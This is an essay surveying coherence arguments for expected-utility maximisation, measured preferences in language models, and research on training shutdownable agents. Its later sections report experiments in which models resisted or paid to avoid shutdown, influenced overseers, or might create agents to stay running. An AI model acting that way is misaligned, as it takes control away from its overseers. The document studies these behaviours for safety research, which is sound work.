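Thornley objected in 2023 that there are no coherence theorems, meaning that no theorem states the first premise. The results people cite for it are all real theorems, but they have different conclusions.

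| Theorem | Starting point | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann-Morgenstern | Preferences over lotteries with known probabilities | The four axioms hold if and only if the agent maximises the expected value of some utility function |
| Savage | Preferences over acts with uncertain results | If certain axioms hold, the agent maximises expected utility, with probabilities derived from its preferences |
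| Dutch book | Degrees of belief that guide betting | The agent will accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss if and only if its beliefs violate the rules of probability |
| Cox | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions | The beliefs have the same structure as probabilities |
| Complete class | A numerical payoff for each result | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some probabilities, all above zero |

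Neither Savage's theorem nor von Neumann and Morgenstern's shows what an agent loses by violating the axioms. The two differ mainly in that Savage's doesn't require the agent to be told the probabilities. If someone would rather win £10 when one horse wins than when another does, Savage infers that she thinks the first horse is more likely to win.

Dutch book arguments do involve losses. Suppose someone thinks that rain tomorrow is 60% likely and that a dry day is also 60% likely. She will pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains and 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't, so she is certain to lose 20p. She can fix this by changing her beliefs, but she might still have cyclic preferences among pizzas or a preferential gap between two careers. Cox's theorem is also about beliefs, and doesn't involve losses or preferences.

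In a 2007 paper, Omohundro tries to derive expected utility directly from the absence of vulnerabilities. According to Thornley, Omohundro overlooks completeness, so he treats any relation without cycles as transitive and any transitive relation as a complete ranking. He also overlooks continuity. For risky choices, Omohundro offers a simplified version of a 1987 argument by Green, who assumes every von Neumann-Morgenstern axiom except independence.

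### The complete class theorem

Abraham Wald's complete class theorem comes closest to the first premise because it connects dominance with expected utility. Suppose a forager finds a mushroom that is either edible or poisonous. Eating an edible one is worth 1 to her, eating a poisonous one is worth −1, and leaving either kind is worth 0. She has a test that shows green for 80% of edible mushrooms and 20% of poisonous ones, and red for the rest. A policy specifies what she does for each result.

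| Policy | Average payoff if edible | Average payoff if poisonous | Best if the probability that it is edible is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always eat | 1 | −1 | 0.8 or more |
| Eat if green | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Never eat | 0 | 0 | 0.2 or less |
| Eat if red | 0.2 | −0.8 | never |

Eating only if the test shows red is a dominated policy, because eating only if it shows green is better in both cases. Each of the other three is best for some probability that the mushroom is edible. The theorem says that this always happens. With finitely many policies and states, the proof has a simple geometric form:

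1. Plot each policy as a point, with its payoff if the mushroom is edible on the horizontal axis and its payoff if it is poisonous on the vertical axis.
2. Let the forager choose between policies at random. The points she can now reach fill a polygon.
3. If nothing dominates a policy, no point of the polygon lies above it without being further left, or to its right without being lower. It therefore lies on the upper-right edge.
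4. We can then draw a downward-sloping line through the policy that has the whole polygon on or below it. The slope gives a positive weight for each state. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights are probabilities for which the policy has the highest expected utility.

Conversely, a policy that maximises expected utility when both states have positive probability can't be dominated, since a policy that did better in one state and no worse in the other would have a higher expected utility.

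The theorem gives us the forager's probabilities, but we supplied the payoffs. Assigning one number to each result assumes that she has complete and transitive preferences over results. Averaging the payoffs also assumes that she should treat the test's known error rate as expected utility theory recommends. The theorem therefore can't show that avoiding dominated strategies leads agents to have complete and transitive preferences.

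Thornley explains where the proof fails for an agent with preferential gaps. We can't represent the agent's preferences with a single utility function, so we can't plot its policies as points of this kind. Without those points, we can't draw the line that gives the probabilities.

We can repair the proof if a finite set of utility functions represents the agent's preferences. We then give each policy one coordinate for each function in each state, and an undominated policy maximises some weighted sum of these coordinates. But the weights may differ between states and between decision problems, so a single set of weights may not fit everything the agent is willing to do.

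### Can money pumps supply the missing theorem?

Rohin Shah replied that the mistake was harmless. He argued that English summaries of theorems always leave out some conditions, and that the complete class theorem does support the first premise if we add that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Thornley accepted the amended statement but did not think the omission was harmless, because completeness and transitivity are a large part of what the coherence argument is supposed to establish.

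Shah also proved a small theorem of the missing kind. Suppose an agent has a price it would pay for every switch from one possible world to another, with a negative price meaning it would need compensation. Suppose no round trip has a positive total price, so nobody can pump the agent for money. If the agent would pay to move from the first world to the second, and from the second to the third, it must demand compensation for going back to the first. Shah acknowledged that the set-up assumes completeness, since every switch has a price.

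Thornley answered that the theorem rules out only cycles. For example, an agent might pay $1 to move from the first world to the second and $1 to move from the second to the third, but demand $1 to move straight from the first to the third and $3 for any step back. Every round trip includes a step back, so the agent always ends with more money than it started with and can't be money-pumped. But it won't pay to move straight from the first world to the third, so its preferences are not transitive.

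Yudkowsky tried to complete the argument in two steps. The first was the usual money pump against cyclic preferences. The second was that if an agent can't compare two goods, a trader can swap them in whichever direction helps complete a money pump, and the agent won't object because it has no preference between them. Yudkowsky said that adding these steps to the complete class theorem produces a coherence theorem.

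Thornley responded to the first step by pointing out that acyclic preferences need not be transitive. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C but has a preferential gap between A and C has no cycle. Another participant in the discussion proposed a money pump for this agent. The agent first chooses between A and C, and might take C. If it does, it then pays a penny to swap C for B and another to swap B for A, ending up with A but two cents poorer than if it had chosen A at the start. Thornley replied that an agent that foresees these offers knows that choosing C leads to A minus two cents, so it will choose A.

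Thornley pointed out, against the second step, that an agent with a gap can refuse a swap, and can avoid the loss by never choosing anything worse than an option it has turned down. Yudkowsky's trader would succeed against an agent that ignores the past and the future and accepts any swap it has no preference against. If "liable" in the first premise covers that agent, the premise may be true of it. But then the second premise implies only that advanced agents will not behave like that, and they can avoid doing so by handling their gaps differently instead of closing them.

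Yudkowsky then asked for an example of agent behaviour that is incoherent without being dominated, and suggested that Thornley's defence amounted to pointing at a rock, which has no preferences to violate. Thornley replied that we can represent a rock as indifferent between everything, so its preferences are complete. A better example is Petersen's agent with gaps. No complete ordering fits its choices from two overlapping menus, but it never takes a prize when a better version of that prize is on the menu.

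Some participants objected to Thornley's terminology. Oliver Habryka said the cited results are real theorems and clearly about coherence. Thornley was happy for others to use the term more broadly, but pointed out that the broader sense doesn't make the first premise true.

Charlie Steiner argued that an agent that avoids money pumps by remembering its past choices looks from the outside as though its preferences were complete. Thornley replied to a similar point that the coherence argument can't be about outward behaviour alone. An agent that pays to swap ice-cream flavours in a circle has a reason to stop if it cares about the flavours, but not if it cares about making that sequence of trades. To predict what the agent will do, we have to say what its preferences are about, and those preferences may turn out to be incomplete.

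Thornley conceded that training could well produce powerful agents that are close to maximising expected utility. He disputed the claim that theorems and money pumps make it likely that a powerful agent that starts out different will later become an expected-utility maximiser.

### Would AI systems avoid exploitation?

Gustafsson uses money pumps to argue that some preferences are irrational, even if no one with those preferences ever meets a trader who exploits them. But to predict whether advanced AI agents will maximise expected utility, we need to know which losses they are likely to face and whether some process will remove the preferences that cause those losses. Training could remove a rational preference and leave an irrational one that does little harm.

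In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales divides the argument into three claims and rejects all of them. The first is that a money pump exists for violations of each von Neumann-Morgenstern axiom. The second is that AI systems at least roughly as capable as humans will not be exploitable in this way. The third is that knowing that these systems maximise expected utility would help us predict their actions.

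The first claim fails for the continuity axiom. Suppose a system prefers A to B and B to C, but prefers B to any gamble between A and C, however unlikely C is. Suppose it also prefers A minus a penny to B. If the system holds a gamble between A and C, it will pay the penny to get A for certain, whether the risk of C is 10% or one in a billion. That may be extravagant, but the payment removes a risk, so the system does not suffer a sure loss. Bales adds that a system might reasonably behave like this if it assigned infinite disvalue to infinite suffering. Unlike Thornley, Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness works if preferences are simply dispositions to choose, but does not defend this view in detail.

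Bales challenges the second claim by pointing out that competition does not always remove exploitable preferences. Company boards face strong commercial pressure, but many decide by majority vote. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, the board's majority preferences form a cycle. Presumably such cycles do companies little harm, or majority voting has other advantages. The comparison is loose because a board can refuse to reopen old decisions, but an AI agent could do the same.

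Bales also thinks the benefits of satisfying the axioms are smaller than they seem. To exploit an agent's preferences, someone has to know what they are and control the goods involved. Even an agent that satisfies every axiom can lose money to a fraudster or to an investor who understands the market better.

Making a system coherent also takes effort that developers could instead spend on teaching it about financial markets. Calculating expected utility exactly is intractable if the descriptions of the world are detailed enough. A system that designs its own successor may also have reason not to make the successor coherent. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and could break the cycle by giving its successor a preference for A over C. The successor would then pay to get A instead of C, which is a worse result by the original system's preferences. This is a good objection to the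 claim that self-improvement must remove cycles. It has less force for gaps in preferences, because filling a gap need not reverse any preference the system already has.

Like Shah, Bales rejects the third claim because any behaviour maximises some utility function. Bales adds that limiting the utility functions we may attribute to a system is not enough. If we may attribute any beliefs we like to it, we can still explain almost anything it does, so we also need to limit the probabilities.

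### The case for expecting coherence

On Arbital, Yudkowsky gives a good answer to the point about computing resources. He accepts that no agent with limited resources can be perfectly coherent, but argues that we should not expect to be able to name in advance a large violation that an advanced agent will commit. If a violation is simple enough for humans to predict, a more capable agent can also find it, and if it does enough damage for humans to care about, it is worth removing.

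This argument doesn't depend on traders either, since the taxi passenger loses $150 without meeting one. Bales accepts that such losses can arise, but replies that they give agents a reason to avoid only the patterns that are likely to occur. This reply weakens Omohundro's claim that self-improving systems will remove every vulnerability they discover, but Yudkowsky's narrower claim requires only that they remove the damaging ones.

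Yudkowsky lists several ways the prediction could fail. Someone might build a powerful system by running fixed algorithms on a huge amount of computing power and prevent the system from modifying itself. Expected utility theory might have a better alternative that nobody has discovered yet. An agent might also have a predictable kind of incoherence that does it no damage, so that removing it isn't worth even a little computing power.

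Thornley's agents seem to fit this last description. Humans can predict that these agents will have gaps in their preferences, and the agents probably have the resources to close them. But if they already handle the gaps well, closing them would not prevent any sure loss. The best argument for expecting coherence therefore gives good reason to expect agents to avoid cyclic preferences that lead to losses, but much less reason to expect their preferences to be complete.

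### The weaker conclusions that survive

We can reasonably predict that advanced agents will not keep paying to return to where they started, at least in situations they meet often. This prediction doesn't depend on a theorem about expected utility, only on a process that can detect and correct losses. Bales accepts a somewhat broader prediction, that pressure against exploitation will push AI systems closer to maximising expected utility than they would otherwise be, especially where exploitation is a serious risk. But this prediction doesn't specify how close they will get.

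The complete class theorem also supports the conclusion that, if we already know an agent assigns a utility to every result and values known risks at their expected utility, an undominated policy will maximise expected utility for some probabilities. This could help us analyse a system built to maximise a given score, but it isn't evidence that other systems will become like that one.

There may be better reasons to expect advanced agents to maximise expected utility. *Math for AI safety* points out that reinforcement learning, the dominant technique for training AI agents, gives them an explicit objective by scoring their actions with a numerical reward. This is a reason to expect them to behave more like maximisers, but it doesn't tell us which utility function would describe a trained agent in new situations. The paper says a theory that could predict this from the agent's training would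 be an important advance.

The worry that AI agents will seek power doesn't depend on the coherence argument. Bales gives the example of an agent whose goal is to win as many chess games as possible, with no limit on where or when. An agent that pursues such a goal competently has a reason to acquire resources and stay in operation, whether or not its preferences satisfy every axiom. An agent with several utility functions would also prefer more computing power, other things being equal, if it led to better results on all of them.

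## Preferences measured in AI systems and preferences trained into them

The coherence argument predicts how advanced AI agents will choose, and since 2025 several research groups have measured how existing systems choose. They have mostly studied large language models, programs that developers train first to predict text and then to respond to requests. An experimenter can ask a language model the same question a hundred times, each time in a new conversation with no memory of the earlier answers, which isn't possible with a person.

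### Five hundred outcomes, two at a time

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a new carbon tax in the United States and an asteroid hitting the Earth. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time, labelled A and B, and asked each model to say which it would prefer and to answer with only that letter. In most experiments they asked each question ten times and in both orders, so the result for each pair was how often the model chose each outcome.

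They then assumed that a model's utility for an outcome x varies from answer to answer, following a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x). The model chooses whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment, so it chooses x over y with probability

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The means form an ordering. The better the formula predicts choices that Mazeika and colleagues left out of the fitting, the closer the model comes to having one.

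Larger models favoured one option more decisively, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices more accurately. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly selected trios of outcomes formed a cycle. Random choices would produce cycles in 25% of trios, since two of the eight possible patterns of three choices are cycles. In larger models, the utility of a gamble, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, was also closer to the average utility of its prizes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

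These results are strong evidence that the models' answers are more than a jumble of unrelated opinions. They are weaker evidence of transitivity, because three randomly chosen outcomes are rarely a hard test of it. For example, almost any way of answering will rank a kayak above an asteroid impact. Tversky's gambles were a harder test because they differed only slightly.

Mazeika and colleagues also treat decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but a model that was indifferent between all 500 outcomes would have complete preferences and the lowest possible decisiveness score.

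### Closer options and real tasks

Cycles seem to be more common when the options are alike. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports that language models judging long answers to the same question violated transitivity at rates of 4.7% (GPT-4o), 12.2% (Llama-4) and 15.3% (Gemini-2.5). These models were judging quality, though, and a model might be less consistent about quality than about what it would choose for itself.

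When a model only names a letter, its choice has no consequences for it. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) therefore made 20 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4, carry out whatever they chose. In one experiment a model chose which of two questions to answer, and in another it chose which of two professional tasks to start. The models tended to choose explaining concepts and avoid making ethical judgements or recommending products. Their preferences were strong enough that a typical model would choose its favourite kind of question over its least favourite about 97% of the time. More capable models had stronger preferences and fewer cycles, as Mazeika and colleagues found for stated preferences.

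Wang and colleagues calculated these preferences by fitting a single score to each option, so the rankings are necessarily orderings, and only the count of cycles tests transitivity. Several models strongly favoured whichever option appeared in a particular position, so Wang and colleagues estimated this bias separately to keep it out of the scores. They mention concurrent work in which Yamin and colleagues found only moderate coherence in models' revealed preferences.

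Choices in these experiments have consequences, but accepting one offer never determines the next. Wang and colleagues did give models up to ten turns of free time with a computer, but they recorded only how the models used that time. The experiments therefore don't show whether a model whose separate answers form a cycle would pay for a series of trades that returned it to where it started.

### One noisy ordering or several

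People's choices can form a cycle because their rankings vary from one occasion to the next, and the same could be true of a language model. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tests this on seven open-weight models. The researchers asked the models which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people to sacrifice to a runaway car, which of two American cities had more people, and which of two radioactive isotopes had the longer half-life. Each of the four sets had 50 items, and the researchers asked about every pair in each set, varying the wording, order and labels.

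Their test relies on strong stochastic transitivity. If a model chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, this condition requires it to choose A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. An ordering with the same amount of random noise on every option always satisfies the condition. In nearly every case, the models violated it by more than such noise could explain, and the violations remained when Chawla and colleagues compared only answers to the same wording in the same order. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

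Most violations of the condition are milder than this cycle, and a single ordering can produce them if some options are noisier than others, which the formula used by Mazeika and colleagues allows. Suppose A and B have mean utilities of 2 and 1 with almost no noise, and C has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5. The model will nearly always choose A over B and will choose B over C 58% of the time, but it will choose A over C only 66% of the time. The cycle is harder to explain with a single ordering, because under that formula the option with the higher mean is always chosen more than half the time.

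Chawla and colleagues propose that a model has several orderings and uses one at random for each answer. For the car dilemmas, they estimate that GPT-OSS 20B has the equivalent of 3.9 equally common orderings, human respondents have 2.6, and Gemma 4 31B has one. They suggest that each ordering reflects a different system of values, picked up from the many people who wrote the training text.

The factual questions cast doubt on this interpretation. OLMo 3 7B's comparisons of city populations required the equivalent of 4.9 orderings, although only one order is correct. When a model lacks the relevant facts, it may guess from different clues on different occasions, and it could do the same with moral dilemmas. The highest estimates are also uncertain because the method became less reliable in tests on simulated data with five orderings.

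Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that cycles follow from how language models work. A language model gives each possible next word a probability. Suppose its probabilities for answers about A, B and C reflect the following uncertainty about how to rank them.

| Ranking | Probability |
|---|---|
| A ≻ B ≻ C | 0.4 |
| B ≻ C ≻ A | 0.2 |
| C ≻ A ≻ B | 0.2 |
| C ≻ B ≻ A | 0.2 |

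The rankings that put A above B have a total probability of 0.6, as do those that put B above C and those that put C above A. A model that always gives the more probable answer will therefore choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. A company board that decides by majority vote can choose in the same kind of cycle. Goldstein concludes that a trader could use the model's cycle as a money pump.

But if one ranking had a probability above one half, every answer would follow it and there would be no cycle. Goldstein's conclusion therefore requires models to remain uncertain about what to prefer, and the low rates of cycles in the largest models suggest that they often aren't uncertain enough. Goldstein also accepts that a model may avoid the problem within one conversation, where it can see its earlier trades.

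### What a forced choice cannot show

Some models choose the same letter even when the experimenter swaps the two outcomes. When neither outcome was a clear favourite, GPT-4o tended to answer A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet B. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into an even split. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this split as indifference and point out that averaging makes the fitted utilities predict the models' choices much better.

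The split could also come from a preferential gap. The instructions don't allow a model to answer that it can't rank the outcomes, and the formula couldn't represent that answer. A model with a gap still has to name a letter, and it may choose at random or by position, as an indifferent model would.

A sweetening test could help separate the two. Suppose a model splits evenly between A and B, and we add a small improvement to A. The table shows how often it should then make each choice, assuming it chooses at random when it has a tie or a gap. The 70% figure is only an example.

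| Attitude to A and B | A over B | A⁺ over A | A⁺ over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie, without noise | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Tie, with equal noise on every option | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| Gap | 50% | 100% | 50% |

The last row violates strong stochastic transitivity, so some of the violations Chawla and colleagues found could in principle come from gaps. They didn't design their items to test this, and neither did Mazeika and colleagues, whose outcomes mostly have little to do with one another.

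Even a clear result would have other explanations. A model that doesn't know which of two towns is larger still won't know after we add ten people to one of them, although the populations have a complete order. A model that picks one of several orderings at random would also match the last row, provided that all of them rank A⁺ above A. Experiments that use only pairs can't distinguish this kind of model from one that follows maximality, but offering three options could. With the earlier scores of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4), a model that picked one weighting of the scores each time would never choose the third option, while one that followed maximality might.

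Forcing people to choose causes a similar problem. Developers often train language models by asking people which of two answers is better. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that a person who has to choose between options she can't compare will look irrational to a system that learns from her choices, because she may choose differently on different occasions.

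This matters in their model of an AI assistant learning what a person wants. If the person is fully rational, the assistant always does best to leave her in control. If she sometimes makes mistakes, the assistant will reliably leave her in control only if it keeps track of its uncertainty about her preferences. An assistant that mistakes gaps in her preferences for errors therefore has less reason to defer to her. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that such systems should allow for incomplete preferences.

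### Can an optimiser recognise a gap?

*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang 2025) argues that current AI agents can't recognise when options are incomparable, because their designers build them to optimise. An agent with several objectives usually handles them in one of two ways. It may combine them into a weighted sum, as a self-driving car's planning software does with safety, comfort and progress, so that any two options either tie or have a definite ranking. Or it may list the options that no other option beats on one objective without doing worse on another. Two options on this list can be tied or incomparable, or one can be far better than the other. Wang's example of the last case is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake.

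This is a fair criticism of both methods, but an agent could store several acceptable weightings, like Patricia's two utility functions, and recognise a gap when these rank the options differently. No acceptable weighting would put the cake first. Wang explores a solution that uses an ensemble and accepts that the argument doesn't apply directly to advanced language models, which can at least say that a choice is hard.

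Wang also argues that even an agent that recognised a hard choice could not resolve it as people sometimes do, by deliberating until they form a preference. To do that, the agent would have to modify its own objectives, and it is unclear whether we should want it to have that much autonomy. For some purposes the inability would be an advantage, because designers may want the gaps in the agent's preferences to remain.

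### No preference about when to stop

Further training can change which options a model prefers. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the majority on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. Thornley proposes training agents to have preferential gaps, so that they have no reason to resist shutdown.

The proposal is a response to a theorem by Thornley about agents with complete preferences. Given some further conditions, such an agent will try to prevent anyone from pressing its shutdown button if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed. If it prefers what it expects after shutdown, it will try to get the button pressed. Indifference would be a fragile solution because the slightest gain from running longer would make the agent prefer to keep running, whereas a preferential gap can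 remain despite such gains.

Thornley therefore wants an agent to have preferences only between histories of equal length, where length is how long the agent runs before shutdown. The agent may prefer doing a day's work well to doing it badly, but it lacks a preference between any one-day history and any two-day history.

Thornley considers an agent that, when it can be sure how long each option will let it run, chooses a length at random and then the best history of that length. In most real situations, every option leaves some chance of an early shutdown and some chance of a late one. Thornley proves that, given some other conditions, the agent then adds up how well each option does at each length and ignores how likely each length is. For example, it would not give up one point to make a late shutdown more likely.

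| Option | Score if shut down early | Score if shut down late | Chance of late shutdown | Expected score | Sum of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | 10 | 20 | 10% | 11 | 30 |
| Pay for a delay | 9 | 19 | 90% | 18 | 28 |

An agent that maximised its expected score would give up some score to change the shutdown time. Thornley's agent compares 30 with 28 and doesn't change it, as long as its preferential gaps last and trammelling doesn't fill them.

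### A reward for varying the length

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, devised a reward function to train such agents and tested it on simple agents in a single gridworld, a small grid of squares that the agent moves around to collect coins. Each grid has a button that delays shutdown. The agent plays a series of runs in grids that look the same to it. In run number i, its reward for a coin of value c is

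λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here k is the number of lengths available, a is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose the same length as it does now, and m is the most it could collect in a run of that length. The constant λ is between 0 and 1. Dividing by m means the agent earns no more for the best long run than for the best short one. The other factor penalises repetition. With two lengths and λ = 0.9, this factor is 1 in the first run. In the second, it is about 0.95 if the agent repeats its first choice and 1.05 if it switches.

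The experimenters hide earlier runs from the agent because it could otherwise alternate between lengths. If it always collects the best coins, it earns about 1.95 over two runs by choosing the same length both times, and about 2.00 on average by choosing at random. Within a run, the agent can still remember what it has turned down, which it may need to do to avoid a sure loss.

Two measures, both defined for a policy, show how well the training works.

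- Neutrality is −Σ Pr(l) log₂ Pr(l), where Pr(l) is the probability that the agent chooses length l. With two lengths, it is 0 if the agent always chooses the same one and 1 if it chooses each half the time.
- Usefulness is the average fraction of the available coins that the agent collects, where "available" means the most it could have collected in a run of the length it chose.

Suppose the agent can reach a coin worth 2 before shutdown, or press the button and reach one worth 4. If it always presses the button and takes the 4, its Usefulness is 1 and its Neutrality is 0. If it takes each coin half the time, both scores are 1. Thornley and colleagues proved that every policy that maximises the reward over a series of two or more runs has the highest possible score on both measures.

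In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) asked whether the training carries over to situations an agent hasn't seen. They trained neural networks on 976 gridworlds with two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 new ones. They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written descriptions of similar choices. For comparison, they trained other agents with an ordinary reward for each coin.

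| Agent | Usefulness, ordinary reward | Neutrality, ordinary reward | Usefulness, new reward | Neutrality, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| A2C | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The higher Usefulness of the neural networks surprised Cullen and colleagues. The agents with the ordinary reward did better on the training grids but worse on new ones, so perhaps choosing at random kept the other agents from overfitting to the training grids.

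Cullen and colleagues say that an agent lacks a preference if it chooses at random, so their Neutrality score doesn't distinguish a gap from a tie. The language-model test offers some further evidence, because the coin values varied. The smaller coin was worth between 30 and 50, and the larger one, which the model could reach only by delaying shutdown, was worth up to 55. If a short run with 30 tied with a long run with 31, the model should always prefer a long run with 55 to the short one. But its average Neutrality was so high that it must have chosen almost at random whatever the coins were worth, as an agent with a gap would. We could still fit an ordering by describing each outcome as a fraction of the coins available, but then the description of an outcome would depend on which other options were available.

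### Paying to avoid shutdown

A random choice between lengths is useful for safety only if the agent also won't accept worse results to influence its shutdown. Cullen and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-3B on 100 prompts in which it could raise its expected reward by influencing a human overseer, though it would do worse for each length. Models trained with the ordinary reward influenced the overseer 91% of the time, compared with 47% for those trained with the new reward.

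A later version of the paper, also called *Towards shutdownable agents*, reports a larger test with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. After training, both models chose short and long runs almost equally often on new kinds of task. The researchers then gave them 500 prompts like the choice in the table above, where paying for a delay raises the expected score but lowers the score for each length. Training had included no choices between uncertain outcomes.

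| Model | Average probability of paying, before | After | Prompts where paying was the likeliest answer, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.62 | 0.30 | 59% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.42 | 0.23 | 53% | 0% |

Extra randomness doesn't fully explain the change, because it would have moved the probabilities towards one half. But the trained models' safety depends on how they produce answers. A model that always gave its most likely answer would hardly ever pay for a delay, while one that sampled answers according to their probabilities would still pay in roughly a quarter of cases.

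Further tests suggest that the two models learned different things. Qwen favoured influencing its shutdown when this improved its score for each length, and was close to indifferent when it made no difference to those scores, roughly as the theory predicts. Llama was reluctant to influence its shutdown even when doing so would have improved its score for each length, so it may have learned to avoid influencing shutdown instead of learning the intended preferences.

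Those preferences wouldn't rule out every way of staying in operation. In the discussion of *Towards shutdownable agents*, a defender of the proposal accepts that an agent might create other agents if doing so helped enough at each length. The defender replies that the agent wouldn't sacrifice anything to hide them, so people would probably notice.

### What the gaps cost

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that the method lowers performance and that the Usefulness score does not reflect the loss. In the example with two coins, an agent that always presses the button collects 4, while the neutral agent collects 3 on average. If the larger coin were worth 400, the first agent would collect 400 and the neutral agent 201 on average. The neutral agent ignores how pressing the button affects how long it will run. Thorstad compares it to someone who refuses to pay taxes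 because they would have more money that way whether or not they go to jail, ignoring that not paying makes jail more likely.

Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. They chose it because rewarding the total number of coins would teach the agent to prefer longer runs. They cite Thornley's argument that these agents can be useful in the ordinary sense, and plan to test it. When every option leaves some chance of each run length, the agent works as well as it can for each length instead of deciding at random when to stop. Similarly, people who can't affect when they will die still have reasons to do one thing rather than another.

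Some loss remains even then. The agent that refused to pay for a delay gave up 7 points of expected score, but an agent that took those points would be paying to avoid shutdown. Thorstad is therefore right that the method causes a loss, but eliminating that loss would also eliminate the protection. The loss matters less when the operators can extend a run themselves.

Whether the protection is worth its drawbacks depends on how agents would behave without it. Thorstad points out that a dog may want to eat something it finds on a walk and still drop it when told to. Similarly, an agent could prefer to keep working until someone asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop, especially since the request is evidence that continuing would do harm.

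The experiments that Thorstad discusses partly support this view. Schlatter and colleagues warned models during a task that they were about to be shut down, and o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 avoided shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Other researchers eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. Cullen and colleagues intend their method as a backstop for agents that training has failed to align, and ordinary obedience can't serve that purpose.

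An agent that prefers to stop only when asked doesn't need gaps in its preferences, because those preferences can depend on whether a history includes the request. Benavoli and colleagues propose a design of this kind, in which obeying a shutdown instruction takes strict priority over every other goal. Like the rule that a taxi should put safety first, this design gives up continuity instead of completeness. However, once told to stop, the agent would sacrifice any amount of work for the smallest reduction in the chance that it keeps running. That does no harm if stopping is simple and certain, but an agent that could never be quite sure it had stopped might take extreme measures to make sure.
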